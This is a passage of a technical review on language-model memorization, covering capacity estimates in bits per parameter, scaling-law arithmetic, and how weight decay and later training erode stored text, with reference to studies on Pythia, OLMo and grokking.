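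A short code alone is not a sign of memorization, because a model that can do arithmetic could compress the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ to almost nothing without having seen them before. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which approximates the general patterns in the data. The "unintended memorization" of a passage x is its code length under the reference model minus its code length when the trained model is available as well:

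$$\text{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) - \big(-\log_2 \max\{p_{\text{ref}}(x),\, p_{\text{trained}}(x)\}\big).$$

The formula takes the maximum because someone with both models would encode the passage using whichever predicts it better, so memorization cannot be negative.

Suppose a passage has 64 tokens, and the reference model encodes it at an average of 3 bits per token and the trained model at 2. The code lengths are 192 and 128 bits, so the trained model has memorized 64 bits about this passage beyond the general patterns. If the trained model needed 3.5 bits per token, the reference model would give the shorter code and the memorization would be zero.

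Those 64 bits would not make the passage extractable. At 2 bits per token, the model typically gives each correct token a probability of one in four, so the chance of sampling all 64 in a row is 2⁻¹²⁸. The measure therefore counts memorization that is too weak for extraction tests to detect.

### Random strings

The reference is exact for random strings, which a model can predict only by storing them. Morris and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token holds 11 bits and a 64-token sequence holds 704. They trained transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes, for a million steps each, and added up the bits memorized.

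The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. With still more data, the model spread the same number of bits over more sequences.

Most of these models used 16-bit weights, and their average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter. When the researchers switched to 32-bit weights, the average rose by only 9 percent, to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not store any data. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store a dataset.

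### Text without duplicates

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text cut into 64-token sequences, with all duplicates removed. Memorization of individual sequences rose with the number of parameters and fell as the training set grew. With a larger, better-trained model as the reference, total memorization rose as the smaller model filled its capacity, then fell as the data kept growing.

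Loss on unseen text followed a double descent, this time with dataset size rather than model size. It got worse as the data approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it, at about 100,000 sequences. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and that this sharing leads it to generalize. If they are right, capacity pressure caused the improvement.

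With very small training sets, all the sequences were extractable from a 32-token prefix. The extraction rate fell as the training set grew, until it matched the rate for unseen text. So with enough data and no duplication, all the successful extraction came from generalization. The models that showed the size trend did much better on training text than on unseen text, but their training data contained many duplicates, and repeated text is more useful to store.

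When a 20-million-parameter model was trained on more data than it could store, the sequences it memorized most tended to be those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage when given a single token. Rare words take many bits to encode from general patterns, which is probably why storing them saved the most bits.

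The capacity experiments trained tiny models on short sequences, repeating each sequence many times. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and are trained on most passages only a few times. There is some evidence that the capacity estimate holds for larger models. Morris and colleagues used it in a formula to predict how well an attacker can tell training sequences from unseen ones, and the predictions were mostly accurate to within a few percentage points for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

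However, a model does not always need to run out of room before it generalizes. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number, where one short algorithm gives every answer. Many of the smaller models had enough capacity to store all the training answers but learned the general rule straight away. Song and Ye's explanation is that small models memorize slowly, so they learn the general rule first. Larger models memorize faster, and for most of the primes tested, those above a certain size stored the training answers first and generalized only later.

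Their measurements also suggest that a model does not have to be full for capacity to matter. The time a model needed to memorize random answers grew exponentially with the share of its capacity those answers would fill. Going from 2 percent to 51 percent of capacity increased the time about 240-fold. However, the larger models tended to memorize first, which fits the argument from memorization better than the results on text do.

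### Other estimates of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models store, rather than how much exact text. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, and trained models on short biographies. Each biography is a paragraph long, but the attributes in it carry a little under 50 bits, judging from the number of possible values.

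Models that saw every fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. This is not verbatim memorization, because the biographies varied in wording and the models could use the facts to answer questions. The 2-bit figure may be lower than the 3.6-bit estimate partly because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although the models also have to learn sentence structure.

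The space available for useful facts also depends on what else is in the training data. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, models that saw the useful facts 100 times stored 20 times less of them. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly argues that structured knowledge in large language models crowds out random facts, leaving them far less space than the number of parameters suggests.

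Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that capacity is proportional to size. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate vector for every entity and so grows with the dataset. For the largest dataset, the table contained 99 percent of the parameters. Counting every parameter, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Language models have a fixed vocabulary, and the experiments did not test whether the logarithmic pattern holds in that case.

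The same study provides evidence that models can store facts in less room when the data is regular. Some datasets followed rules, such as a sibling relation that always holds in both directions, and a network could learn these with less width than it needed for an equal number of unrelated facts. The saving appeared only when the researchers tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule along with the basic settings. With less tuning, the regular facts took as much width as the unrelated ones.

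Nguyen and colleagues estimated a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter from experiments with random bit strings. Their 90 percent threshold for counting a string as memorized and their use of one learning rate for all models may both have lowered the estimate. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a higher figure for adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a finished language model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored 2 bits per added parameter, and longer training might have raised this figure.

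| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to sums | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bit strings | 0.5 to 1 |

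The estimates differ by a factor of about seven, depending on how the model was trained and what counts as stored. The calculations below use the highest estimate, 3.6 bits, because it most favours the view that large models have spare capacity.

### More text than fits

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

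To estimate how much there is to store, we need to know how many bits per token remain after the model has used its general knowledge. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

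The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, the second is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.95. The loss uses natural logarithms, so this equals about 2.8 bits per token. Over the whole training set, that comes to 42 trillion bits, or 5.3 terabytes, which is about 1,500 times what the model can store.

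This calculation is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer, and the capacity estimate comes from models hundreds of times smaller. But no plausible correction would close the gap. If nine-tenths of the training text were copies, the rest would still need about 150 times the model's capacity. Even if the model could use all 16 bits of every weight to store text, the training text would need more than 300 times that space.

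The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for some older models. The parameter and token counts for the first four models below come from Hoffmann and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from the 3.6-bit estimate and the loss formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Capacity (trillion bits) | Bits left to explain (trillions) | Bits left ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
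| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.03 | 42 | 1,500 |

In theory, MT-NLG and Gopher had enough capacity to store all their training text. They probably did not store it all, because most passages would have appeared only once or a few times, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store only half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000. Still, capacity pressure on these models may have been fairly weak. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that such models were badly undertrained and that developers should double the training data whenever they double the parameters. Under that rule, the ratio of data to capacity hardly changes with size, so capacity pressure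 need not ease as models grow.

The GPT-Neo models used in the best-known measurement of the size trend were also too small to store all their training data. Chinchilla can compress many parts of the Pile to around 0.6 bits per byte. At that rate, even the compressed version of the 825-gigabyte collection would take about 500 billion bits, more than 20 times what the largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, could hold.

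Models like these therefore have too few parameters to fit all of their data exactly, which means they are not overparameterized. This supports Rohin Shah's side of his dispute with Hubinger about double descent.

A model is under capacity pressure when it lacks room for everything useful. Lacking room for the whole training set doesn't establish this, because a passage that never comes up again is not useful to store. The size term in the formula is better evidence. It describes the loss that would remain with unlimited training data because the model is small. For 8 billion parameters it is 0.17 nats, or about a quarter of a bit, per token. More parameters would have improved the predictions, so the model lacked room for some useful information.

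Capacity pressure makes a model select what to store, but the model can still store some text, and we would expect it to store more when its capacity grows. If a larger model stores more text than a smaller one, this doesn't show that the smaller one had plenty of room. This is the main reply to the second premise of the argument from memorization, that strong compression pressure would have prevented the storage of text or removed it later.

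At 2.8 bits per token, a whole novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 280,000 bits, about a millionth of the capacity of a model with 70 billion parameters. If the book is common enough in the training data, memorizing it could easily be worthwhile even under severe capacity pressure.

The reply has two limits. First, models without any capacity pressure might also store more as they grow, so the size trend cannot show that the pressure is strong. Second, the reply applies only to pressure from a lack of room. If training instead penalized every stored bit by a fixed amount, a model would stop storing text once the benefit fell below the penalty, even if it had room left. More memorization in larger models would count against strong pressure of that kind, unless the penalty per bit fell as models got larger.

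### Which content gets the space

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what a model keeps when it cannot keep everything. They began with small networks that learn a mixture of simple prediction tasks, each of which depends on several features of the input. In this setting they proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

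$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \, \lambda_{k,j},$$

where π_k is how often task k occurs and λ_{k,j} is how much its feature j contributes to solving it.

Suppose a common task makes up 92 percent of the data and a rare one 8 percent, and that each task has four features, which contribute 1, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all of them for the common task. The rare task gets its first feature only when there is room for four. The smaller network could represent the rare task, but the three common-task features have higher utility.

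Huang and colleagues found that a network trained by gradient descent reaches much the same result through interference between tasks, without calculating utilities. A small network learned something about a rare task from a batch of examples, but updates from the common tasks overwrote it before the next rare batch. In a wider network, the common tasks were already well learned and produced only weak updates, so the network kept part of what it had learned about the rare task and built on it with the next batch.

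To test this in language models, the researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks, which involved comparing or adding arbitrary tokens, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. They also solved held-out examples, so they had learned the rules in addition to the training examples.

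The researchers also looked for interference in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. Updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the task in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost unrelated to it in the 1-billion-parameter model. The models learned the task less well when the researchers inserted the same number of examples in occasional large groups instead of spreading them out.

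These results suggest that retaining specific examples can help a model generalize by giving it time to find what the examples have in common. The results do not directly concern recited text, and the researchers did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters or models trained on far more data than usual. They also consider their account only part of the explanation for why larger models do better.

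Nguyen and colleagues observed a similar kind of overwriting in their one-layer models, which forgot the original training strings after the switch to new ones. When the researchers restored the old weights in only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, recall of the original strings rose above chance. The original strings had been stored largely in those layers, and the new strings had replaced them.

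*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes the competition for capacity as a packing problem, in which a well-trained model fills its limited capacity with whatever lowers the loss most for the space it uses. If developers mix a dataset full of facts into web text, learning those facts becomes worthwhile only when the dataset's share of the mixture, or the model's capacity, passes a threshold.

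Much larger models also show evidence of scarcity. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models about 1,400 facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Among 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.91). Release date made no detectable difference. Newer models are much better at reasoning for their size, but not at recalling obscure facts.

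Li's explanation is that better training can make skills more compact, but an arbitrary date takes the same number of bits to store however good the training is. Larger models are usually also trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. But if models had plenty of unused room, we might expect better training methods to have filled more of it by now.

### The value of one more parameter

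A model can be short of room overall and still gain very little from making any one mechanism more compact. The scaling formula gives a way to estimate this gain, though none of these papers contains the following derivation. With unlimited training data, the loss is

$$L(N) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

The reduction in loss from one extra parameter is the negative of the derivative:

$$-\frac{dL}{dN} = \frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha + 1}}.$$

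In a model ten times larger, this is smaller by a factor of 10^(1+α). One extra percent of parameters means N/100 of them, so the reduction is

$$\frac{N}{100} \cdot \frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha+1}} = \frac{\alpha A}{100\,N^{\alpha}},$$

which shrinks only by a factor of 10^α. With α at 0.34, a tenfold larger model gains about 22 times less from one extra parameter, but only about 2.2 times less from one extra percent.

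The value of 0.34 comes from the appendix of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different dataset and obtained 0.353, which gives nearly the same factors. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the original fit and found that it describes the reconstructed data poorly, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues give 0.46 for this exponent, but one of the methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper yields 0.46 for a different quantity, the rate at which the best model size grows with computing power. Even if α were 0.46, the factors would be about 29 and 2.9.

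Huang and colleagues use their exponents to argue that a smaller model cannot learn some of what a larger one learns, even with unlimited data. The original exponents lead to the same conclusion. When model size and data are in the best balance for a given computing budget, the formula implies that the data term is 0.34/0.28, or about 1.2, times the size term. A second model with unlimited data has no data term, but if it is less than about a tenth as large as the first, its size term alone exceeds the first model's total reducible loss, so it can never reach the first model's loss.

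The difference between the two factors matters for the claim that training favours compact search. In Carlsmith's version of the capacity argument, a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work. Suppose a set of stored heuristics takes a million more parameters than a search procedure that does the same job equally well. Putting the freed million to average use would lower the loss by about 7 millionths in a model with 8 billion parameters, and by about a third of a millionth in one with 80 billion. It is unclear whether gradient descent responds to such small differences, since the loss varies far more from one batch to the next.

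If the heuristics instead take up a fixed share of the network, because a larger model has more of them or more detailed ones, the gain from replacing them falls much more slowly as models grow. Capacity pressure may therefore stay substantial for the whole network while becoming negligible for a mechanism of fixed size. For such a mechanism, the scaling formula is a better reason to think the pressure is weak in large models than their ability to recite novels.

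## Whether weight decay removes stored text

Weight decay could work against the storage of text even in a model with spare parameters, because it shrinks the weights no matter how much capacity is in use. The weight changes that encode a passage fade unless later gradients renew them. If decay were strong enough, a model would lose any text that rarely helped it predict, regardless of its size.

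### The update rule

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that applies the shrinkage as a separate term. At each step, a weight θ changes as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. The last term is the gradient step, where m̂ is a running average of recent gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε prevents division by zero. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a λ of 0.1 has become a kind of default.

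With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the old weight by 0.99997. A weight change that later gradients never renew keeps about 74 percent of its size after 10,000 steps and 5 percent after 100,000. Other decay settings give very different results at the same learning rate:

| Decay setting | Left after 10,000 steps | Left after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97 percent | 74 percent |
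| 0.1 | 74 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 | 5 percent | practically nothing |

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so late changes fade more slowly than this. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that the same rule makes each weight a moving average of its past updates. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 33,000 in this example.

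Repetition works against the fading. Suppose a passage recurs every K steps and each occurrence adds the same change to the weights. Right after an occurrence, the accumulated change levels off at

$$\frac{1}{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^K}$$

times the effect of a single occurrence. In the example, that is 3.9 times if the passage recurs every 10,000 steps, but only 1.05 times if it recurs every 100,000. Real gradients shrink once the model predicts the passage well, so the build-up would be smaller, but a common passage can clearly survive a decay that wipes out a rare one.

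Decay does not charge a fixed price per stored bit. It removes the same fraction of every weight, and many small weights can hold a lot of information while adding little to the norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights). The price may also fall as models grow. Suppose that reciting a passage requires a layer to shift one of its outputs by an amount c, and that n weights with equally strong inputs share the work. Each weight supplies c/n, which adds

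$$n \left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{c^2}{n}$$

to the sum of squares. A layer twice as wide could produce the same shift at half the cost. Real networks are more complicated than this, but it shows how a constant decay setting could become a weaker pressure in larger models.

### When decay favours a general rule

The best-developed theory of how weight decay affects memorization comes from research on grokking, in which a network first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples, then learns to solve those too after much more training. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this to competition between two kinds of circuit, or mechanism inside the network. A memorizing circuit stores the training answers, and a generalizing circuit computes them with a rule.

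Each circuit adds to the network's logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities. Once all the training answers are correct, larger logits still lower the loss by making those answers more confident, but they require larger weights. With decay written as a penalty of strength α, training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. If two circuits both give the right answers, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

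A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store another answer for each new training example and so needs more norm to produce a given logit. A generalizing circuit already gets new examples right, so it needs no more norm. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, with weight decay favouring memorization below that size and generalization above it.

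To test this, the researchers trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which allows only 12,769 possible sums. They trained some networks on random answers to get pure memorization, and others on large datasets to get nearly pure generalization. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit, while the norm the generalizing networks needed stayed flat. The norm also varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than the generalizing ones.

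The theory also predicted that a network could unlearn a rule. When the researchers took a network that had mastered addition and kept training it on a small enough subset of the same sums, it went back to memorizing, and its accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. Similar experiments on other tasks gave the same result. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs produced networks that got some new sums right and others wrong.

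The critical size did not depend on the decay strength α. The theory predicts this, because changing α does not alter which circuit is more efficient. Weaker decay slows grokking, but the network should still end up using the same circuit. If a network no longer relies on memorization, that is therefore evidence only of some decay and enough training time, not of strong decay. Even weak decay may be unnecessary, since grokking sometimes happens with none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favors the more efficient circuit.

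In these tasks, one short rule covers all the data. Varma and colleagues caution that language modelling needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and that these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast a network learns them. Weight decay might lead a language model to replace a list of stored sums with a method for adding. But probably no rule could replace the wording of a novel, so the theory gives no reason to expect decay to replace the novel with one.

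### Decay in ordinary language model training

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay does not work in language model training by limiting what the model can fit. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text. The models with decay of 0.1 and 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than the one without decay, whereas a limit on storage would have raised it. Even without decay, the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text was close to zero, so there was little overfitting to prevent.

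They traced the benefit to step size. Decay keeps the weights small, which makes each gradient step larger relative to them. When they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate to match these relative step sizes, it reproduced the whole loss curve of the model with decay. This worked only with high-precision arithmetic. At the lower precision that developers normally use, decay also kept training stable.

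A small average gap does not rule out an effect on memorized text, because heavily duplicated passages are only a small part of the data. Han and colleagues trained eleven versions of OLMo 2 with about 1 billion parameters that differed only in weight decay, from 0 to 1, and compared each model's loss on its training data with its loss on unseen data. The gap shrank steadily as decay increased, so decay does reduce overfitting to the training text. The researchers did not test whether the models could recite any of that text.

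They also measured something closer to compression. In the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, act only through their product. Earlier work by Kobayashi and others showed that penalizing the squared entries of both matrices amounts to penalizing the sum of the product's singular values σ, which measure its strength in independent directions:

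$$\min_{W_K^\top W_Q = M} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert W_K\rVert^2 + \lVert W_Q\rVert^2\right) = \sum_i \sigma_i(M).$$

Such a penalty tends to push some singular values to zero. This lowers the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it uses, so the matrix takes fewer numbers to specify. In this OLMo model, each product has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and a rank of at most 128. At rank 128 it takes about 508,000 numbers to specify, and at rank 64 about 258,000.

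Weight decay could shorten a model's description by lowering the rank of its weight matrices, but at ordinary strengths it barely lowers the rank. With weight decay set to 0.1, the matrices stayed close to full rank. At 1, the rank of the product of W_Q and W_K fell by about half, but a second product in the same layers, which determines what information the model moves, stayed close to full rank.

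Stronger weight decay improved models in short training runs. With 20 tokens per parameter, loss on unseen text was lowest at settings between 0.5 and 1, depending on the model. With 140 tokens per parameter, loss was lower at 0.1 (2.609) than at 0.3 (2.621) or 1 (2.706). Many current models train for far longer than that (Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter), so developers who choose decay by loss on unseen text have little reason to raise it. Han and colleagues found a different reason to raise it, which is that models trained with stronger decay learned new tasks better afterwards, even when their loss beforehand was slightly worse.

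### Forgetting during a training run

The clearest evidence that models forget text they no longer see comes from research on test questions that leak into training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted benchmark questions into the training data 4 to 144 times and compared the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on similar unseen ones. For a 124-million-parameter model, they inserted the questions only early in training. After further training on about 100 tokens of new text per parameter, the model did no better on the inserted questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on the unseen ones.

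To find out what role decay played, they took the model just after it had seen the questions and continued its training with four decay settings. Stronger decay made it forget faster. At 0.1 they followed the forgetting over 62,500 steps, and at the strongest setting over only 120. They compared its speed with the cumulative decay, which is the share of an update made at step t₁ that is left in the weights at step t₂ when the learning rate η varies:

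$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \eta_i \lambda).$$

The models forgot the questions faster than this formula predicts, so something besides weight decay was contributing. In a run without decay, the model still forgot most of what it had gained, though somewhat more slowly, and kept a small advantage on the questions with 144 copies. New text seems to cause much of the forgetting. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new ones, the forgetting levelled off before it was complete.

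After four exposures raised OLMo 7B's accuracy on the leaked questions by 17 percentage points, it too lost 87 percent of that gain over the next 25,000 steps. The 1-billion-parameter version had nearly the same forgetting curve once the researchers rescaled the amount of text by the ratio of the models' sizes. OLMo 7B, with 5.9 times as many parameters, therefore needed about 5.9 times as much new text to forget as much. Larger models retain text longer, which by itself would help to explain why they memorize more.

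Bordt and colleagues also used the cumulative decay to estimate how much large models keep from early training. By the end of OLMo 7B's training, almost nothing would remain of the updates from the first 40 percent. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay of 0.1, the same would hold for the first 10 percent. They consider the data from those periods "likely forgotten". However, they calculated these figures from the training settings rather than by testing the models. Lost updates can also have lasting effects, because they influenced everything the model learned afterwards. All the experiments used benchmark questions, so random strings or unique personal details might fade at a different rate.

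A model can forget most of what it saw early in training and still recite a famous book, because the book's text keeps appearing in the training data. In the same experiments, questions spread evenly through training had the strongest lasting effect on the model, even compared with questions concentrated near the end.

Without planting any text, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found the same role for decay. They took finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and measured their loss on each batch of training data in the order in which the models had seen it. In about 600 such curves, the models predicted some stretches of their training data better than others, and the early batches usually about as badly as unseen text. The shape of the curve depended mainly on the timescale

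$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T},$$

where T is the number of training steps. For the example settings and a run of 100,000 steps, τ is one third, meaning that the weights average over roughly the last third of training. Whether the researchers changed the learning rate, the decay or the batch size, equal values of τ gave nearly the same curve. Here too, early updates lost influence faster than decay alone would explain. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the rest to later training, which changes the network so much that an old update no longer helps with the text that produced it.

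When τ and the number of tokens per parameter were the same, the curves also matched across model sizes, and the best-retained batches stood out by a similar amount. So with these settings matched, larger models did not retain noticeably more of the ordinary text they had seen once. This is some evidence against the idea that weight decay becomes less effective as models grow, although an average over ordinary text could hide a change in how models treat duplicated passages.

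One result hints at the opposite. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data up to 128 times. Passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to leave a stronger trace than those from the next 3 trillion, although neither model could recite any of them. The developers prevented recitation by leaving selected tokens out of the loss during training, so they did not need weight decay for this.

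### Erosion of memorized passages in Pythia

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, by Florian Eichin, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues (2026), comes closest to measuring what decay does to memorized text itself. It splits the change in a model's loss on a passage x during one training step into separate contributions, one from each sequence in the batch, one from the running average of earlier gradients, and one from weight decay. Each contribution has the form

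$$I(x) = -\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos\big(\Phi(x), u\big),$$

where u is what that part of the update subtracts from the weights, and Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the step. The cosine, which the paper calls alignment, shows which way the update pushes. If it is positive, the update makes the model better at predicting the passage, and if it is negative, the update erodes the model's memory of it.

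Eichin and colleagues applied this to saved versions of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 32 recited passages (more than five copies in the training data), 32 recollected ones (five copies or fewer), and two control groups of 32 passages that the model could not reproduce. They excluded code and repetitive text. They then simulated a training step on each saved version, with the chosen passages inserted into a batch of real training data.

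In the 1-billion-parameter model, an update from a memorized passage was unusually effective at lowering the loss on that passage. This alignment was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was already correct for more than 80 percent of the tokens in memorized passages, almost twice the share in the controls. Weight decay and training on other data therefore had most of the training run to undo the memorization.

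From about step 256 until the end of training, updates from other training data increasingly worked against the model's memory of recited passages. Weight decay also worked against it, mostly in the lowest layers, where the model was most sensitive to weight changes. For recollected passages, other data had almost no effect, and the effect of weight decay faded in the second half of training. The researchers conclude that recited text needs repetition because training keeps damaging it, while recollected text is stored in directions in the weights that other updates mostly leave unchanged.

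This result complicates the idea that text must keep recurring in training to remain stored despite weight decay. If that were so, passages with few copies should have been affected most. But the researchers chose only passages that were extractable from the finished model, so the rare passages in the sample are ones the model had retained. The model may have lost many other rare passages, and the experiment does not measure how many.

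Weight decay eroded memorized passages less as the models grew. In the largest ones, shrinking all the weights a little, as decay does, slightly improved the model's predictions of those passages on average. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why larger models memorize more. The trend also fits the calculation in which a wider layer needs less weight norm to store a passage, though the study did not test that explanation.

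Eichin and colleagues also set to zero the weights that had contributed most to memorizing the chosen passages, excluding the embedding layers. When they measured contributions up to step 2,000 and removed 1 in 5,000 of the eligible weights, the finished 1-billion-parameter model could recite almost none of the passages. When they measured contributions up to later points, removing 1 in 50,000, or at most about 20,000 weights, was enough. The smaller removals raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

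Recall can depend on very few weights, but those weights need not contain the text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, switching off a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 memorized passages extractable and raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. The head is more likely to be part of a mechanism that many passages share than to store them all. Searches in the models with 1.4 billion or more parameters found no such head. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tests 20,000 memorized passages per Pythia model and reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses recitation.

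The study has several limitations. It used only 32 passages per group. Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state, so the researchers left out the running average of gradients and estimated the average of their squares from 256 other sequences. They also reconstructed updates at saved points instead of following the actual training. Most importantly for the question of strength, Pythia's decay setting was 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight change would keep about two-thirds of its size over 130,000 steps even if nothing renewed it. This may partly explain why most sequences that the largest Pythia model could recite early in training were still extractable at the end.

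Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less, but contradict their finding that larger models memorize faster. The two studies measured slightly different things. Tirumala and colleagues counted correct next tokens across a whole training set that the models saw many times, while Eichin and colleagues followed passages that each model eventually memorized. Tirumala and colleagues also set weight decay to zero, so their results show what happens to memorized text when only other data can erase it, and are not evidence about the effect of stronger or weaker decay.

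### How strong ordinary decay is

At the usual setting of 0.1, weight decay seems to have a real but modest effect on stored text. It speeds up forgetting and slightly narrows the gap between seen and unseen text. But the attention matrices stay near full rank, models also forget without decay, and stronger settings make predictions worse in long training runs. These findings are better reasons to doubt that decay forces models to be compact than the survival of a famous novel. A novel that recurs throughout training could survive fairly strong decay, because each occurrence restores some of what decay removed.

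The second premise of the argument from memorization is that strong pressure would have prevented or removed the stored text. This premise therefore fails for text that keeps recurring, but it is more plausible for a passage that appears a few times early in a long run and never again. If large models trained with a weight decay of 0.1 could still recite many such passages at the end of training, that would count against strong pressure from decay. The Pythia models do retain some passages that had few copies in the training data, but they were trained with much weaker decay.

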